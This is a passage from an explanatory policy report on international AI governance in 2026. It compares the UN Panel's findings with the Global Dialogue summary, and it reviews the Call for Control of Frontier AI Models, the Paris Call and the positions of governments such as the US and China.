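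Even in the nuclear case, good monitoring has not brought the test ban treaty into force. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that the United States has never ratified it. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring network operates anyway and detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. Technical preparation can speed up negotiations and be useful even without an agreement, but it can't make a government join one.

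### What the Global Dialogue took from the Panel

Governments had their first chance to consider the UN Panel's findings together at the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the session.

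The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas of "emerging convergence". The first is that AI has great promise if countries weigh its risks and build capacity. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills shape who benefits. The third is that human rights, especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

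| Finding or concern in the Panel's July report | Is it in the four areas of convergence? |
| --- | --- |
| A few countries hold most of the computing power | Yes, as a persistent divide |
| Countries need the capacity to shape AI as well as access to it | Yes |
| AI can harm children | Yes |
| AI systems are less reliable in some languages | In part, as "linguistic" implications |
| Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models | No |
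| Nobody has a reliable way to keep agents under control | No |
| AI makes software flaws much easier to find | No |
| Governments may have to act before the evidence is sufficient | No |

The measurement and control problems are therefore the ones the co-chairs did not single out as points on which the participants were converging. Participants may still have raised them, since one of the Dialogue's four themes included human oversight and another covered safe and trustworthy AI.

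Timing explains part of this, because the General Assembly set the Dialogue's subjects in its founding resolution, before the Panel had any members, and the Panel published its report only days before the meeting. Governments' priorities probably mattered more. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first, but the summary's order matches the governments'.

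Civil society groups wanted more specific limits, none of which is among the four areas. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes their request for the summary to include prohibitions on mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal uses of AI, and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse.

Before the session, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had warned against two days of scripted national statements. It recommended using the months before the second session, in May 2027, to deepen the discussions and prepare more structured contributions. Tanner and colleagues summarise a later meeting at which experts were divided. Several were cautiously positive, and more than one saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments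 in the global South to influence the direction of AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. They also pointed out that the Dialogue is mandated to hold only one more session, while the Panel's members serve for three years. Unless the General Assembly extends that mandate, the Dialogue can take up the Panel's findings on agents only once more.

### What the AI summits agreed

The AI summits have been less inclusive than the Dialogue and more focused on frontier models. Hirdaramani's *The UK's AI Safety Summit* reports that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed at Bletchley in November 2023 to work together on identifying the risks of frontier AI. A University of Cambridge commentary welcomed China's involvement but objected that most of the world was absent.

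The 2024 Seoul summit added companies' promises on risk thresholds. By the Paris summit of February 2025, the politics had changed. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to TVC News. Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* reports that the declaration had 61 signatories, including China, but that the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. The 2026 New Delhi summit brought more voluntary commitments.

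These meetings helped to create the safety institutes' network and the International AI Safety Report, but they have not produced a shared threshold or a method for checking whether promises are kept. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* describes a September 2025 letter in which a group of scientists and former leaders asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026.

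### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched the Call on 21 September 2026, the same day that the Panel released its brief on loss of control. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories make three requests:

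- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

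Much of this wording leaves the hard decisions for later. The leaders ask companies for "mandatory" testing but don't say who would enforce it. An institution that can "enable verification" might send inspectors or only approve methods for others to use. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The technical work is also at very different stages. An institution could start collecting incident reports fairly soon, but it couldn't convene states over a threshold until governments agree on a common one.

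When the Call was published, its 22 signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Eleven of the countries are in Europe, and the others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Accounts differ on whether France signed, but it is not on the Finnish president's list. The United States, China and the United Kingdom are also missing from the list. Other leaders can still sign.

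Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). States founded the IAEA in 1957, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require most countries to accept its inspections until 1970. A new AI body could likewise begin with modest powers. However, the treaty does not oblige the five recognised nuclear-armed states, which include the United States and China, to accept the same inspections. An AI institution that exempted those two countries would not cover about 90% of the computing power in the largest known clusters.

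### What has followed

On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, where leaders of AI companies supported international action. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and a system of evaluations to track progress around the world.

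In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, made a narrower proposal (*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). They called for a body to oversee containment standards for models that can carry out cyberattacks, and for a register of serious security incidents. Developers would at first have to keep such models off external networks. An assessor could check compliance with this rule more easily than with a general demand for human control.

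The Paris Call of 9 November followed most directly from the Call for Control, which it refers to by name. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had signed the Call for Control in September. The main addition was ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Google or Meta.

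The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared public repository. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) describes the other commitments. Developers are to disclose known risks, give independent experts access, and create ways to shut down their systems. Governments are to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm across borders and provide confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories will also study a mechanism for international cooperation, which is a more cautious step than founding an institution.

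The Élysée's official version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes "verification" among the areas where results are urgent, but the official Canadian version leaves it out. The Élysée version doesn't define the term there, so it is unclear from the wording whether the signatories want to check commitments or test how models behave.

The US treasury secretary and the leaders of the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, but their countries were not among the first signatories. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to make AI a priority of the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. That would bring the subject to a forum that includes both the United States and China.

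### What the governments want

Supporters of an international institution argue that national rules can't contain a technology whose failures cross borders. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a global body for "technological stability" that would help set rules and limits. Guterres has also urged states to explore an institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Most of the governments that support such an institution have little control over the companies that build the leading models. They therefore have good reason to want one, but they can achieve only so much without the countries that do control those companies.

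The Trump administration rejects the idea. President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would refuse any globalist plan to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The administration argues that heavy rules would slow a technology with large benefits and weaken the United States in its competition with China. It does accept cooperation that it can control or leave. A June executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release. In October the administration lifted its block on American laboratories giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access, and it has agreed to the incident channel with China.

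China presents itself as a supporter of multilateral governance, and it took the opposite position to the United States in the Security Council. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Chinese officials describe the organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai, as a platform for cooperation on innovation. A Chinese government research academy has separately invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models. However, China has not joined the Call for Control, which proposes a global institution.

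Many developing countries put capacity first. At the Dialogue, the South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) asked for existing commitments to come with money and measurable progress. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the Dialogue as a response to the growing imbalance of power between governments. Capacity and safety overlap more than the rankings suggest, since frontier testing also needs evaluators who know each country's languages. But a government with little money may reasonably ask why it should pay to study loss of control over AI agents before it has reliable electricity for its data centres.

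### Empty declarations and rival clubs

AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, thinks a new global agreement would distract from existing law. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that negotiations would take years while the companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they have, with large fines and prison sentences for executives. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has also said the AI Act is enough to deal with rogue AI systems, even though the president of her own Commission signed the Call.

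Better enforcement could start sooner than a treaty, and governments can pursue both. But better enforcement would leave gaps between jurisdictions, as the Medicare breach showed.

Others doubt that the declarations will change what companies do. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the Paris Call lacks teeth. The French presidency's announcement of the call included no timetable or penalties. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the September appeals but asked for practical solutions.

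One way to judge whether a declaration is empty is to ask who has to do what, by when, and how an outsider could tell. The number of signatures is a poor guide. The Call for Control identifies who should act but sets no dates. The Paris Call does slightly better, because anyone can see whether the public repository exists and contains the signatories' results, which is much easier than checking a promise of "rigorous safety standards".

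The remaining worry is fragmentation. In the summer of 2026, the G7, the UN, China and the United States each promoted their own arrangements within about six weeks. The American ones included Pax Silica, a group that works to secure chip and AI supply chains. If each group adopts its own tests, developers will face conflicting requirements and governments will struggle to compare results.

The groups are not yet closed blocs. Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and the EU joined Pax Silica in June, and leaders from all four signed the Call in September. Members of several groups could bring a testing protocol from one group to another. Bucknall and colleagues consider shared protocols among the safer subjects for rivals to cooperate on, because the protocols mostly record what everyone already knows. They warn that states also use standards to favour their own companies, but find that the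 most influential standards bodies still work well.
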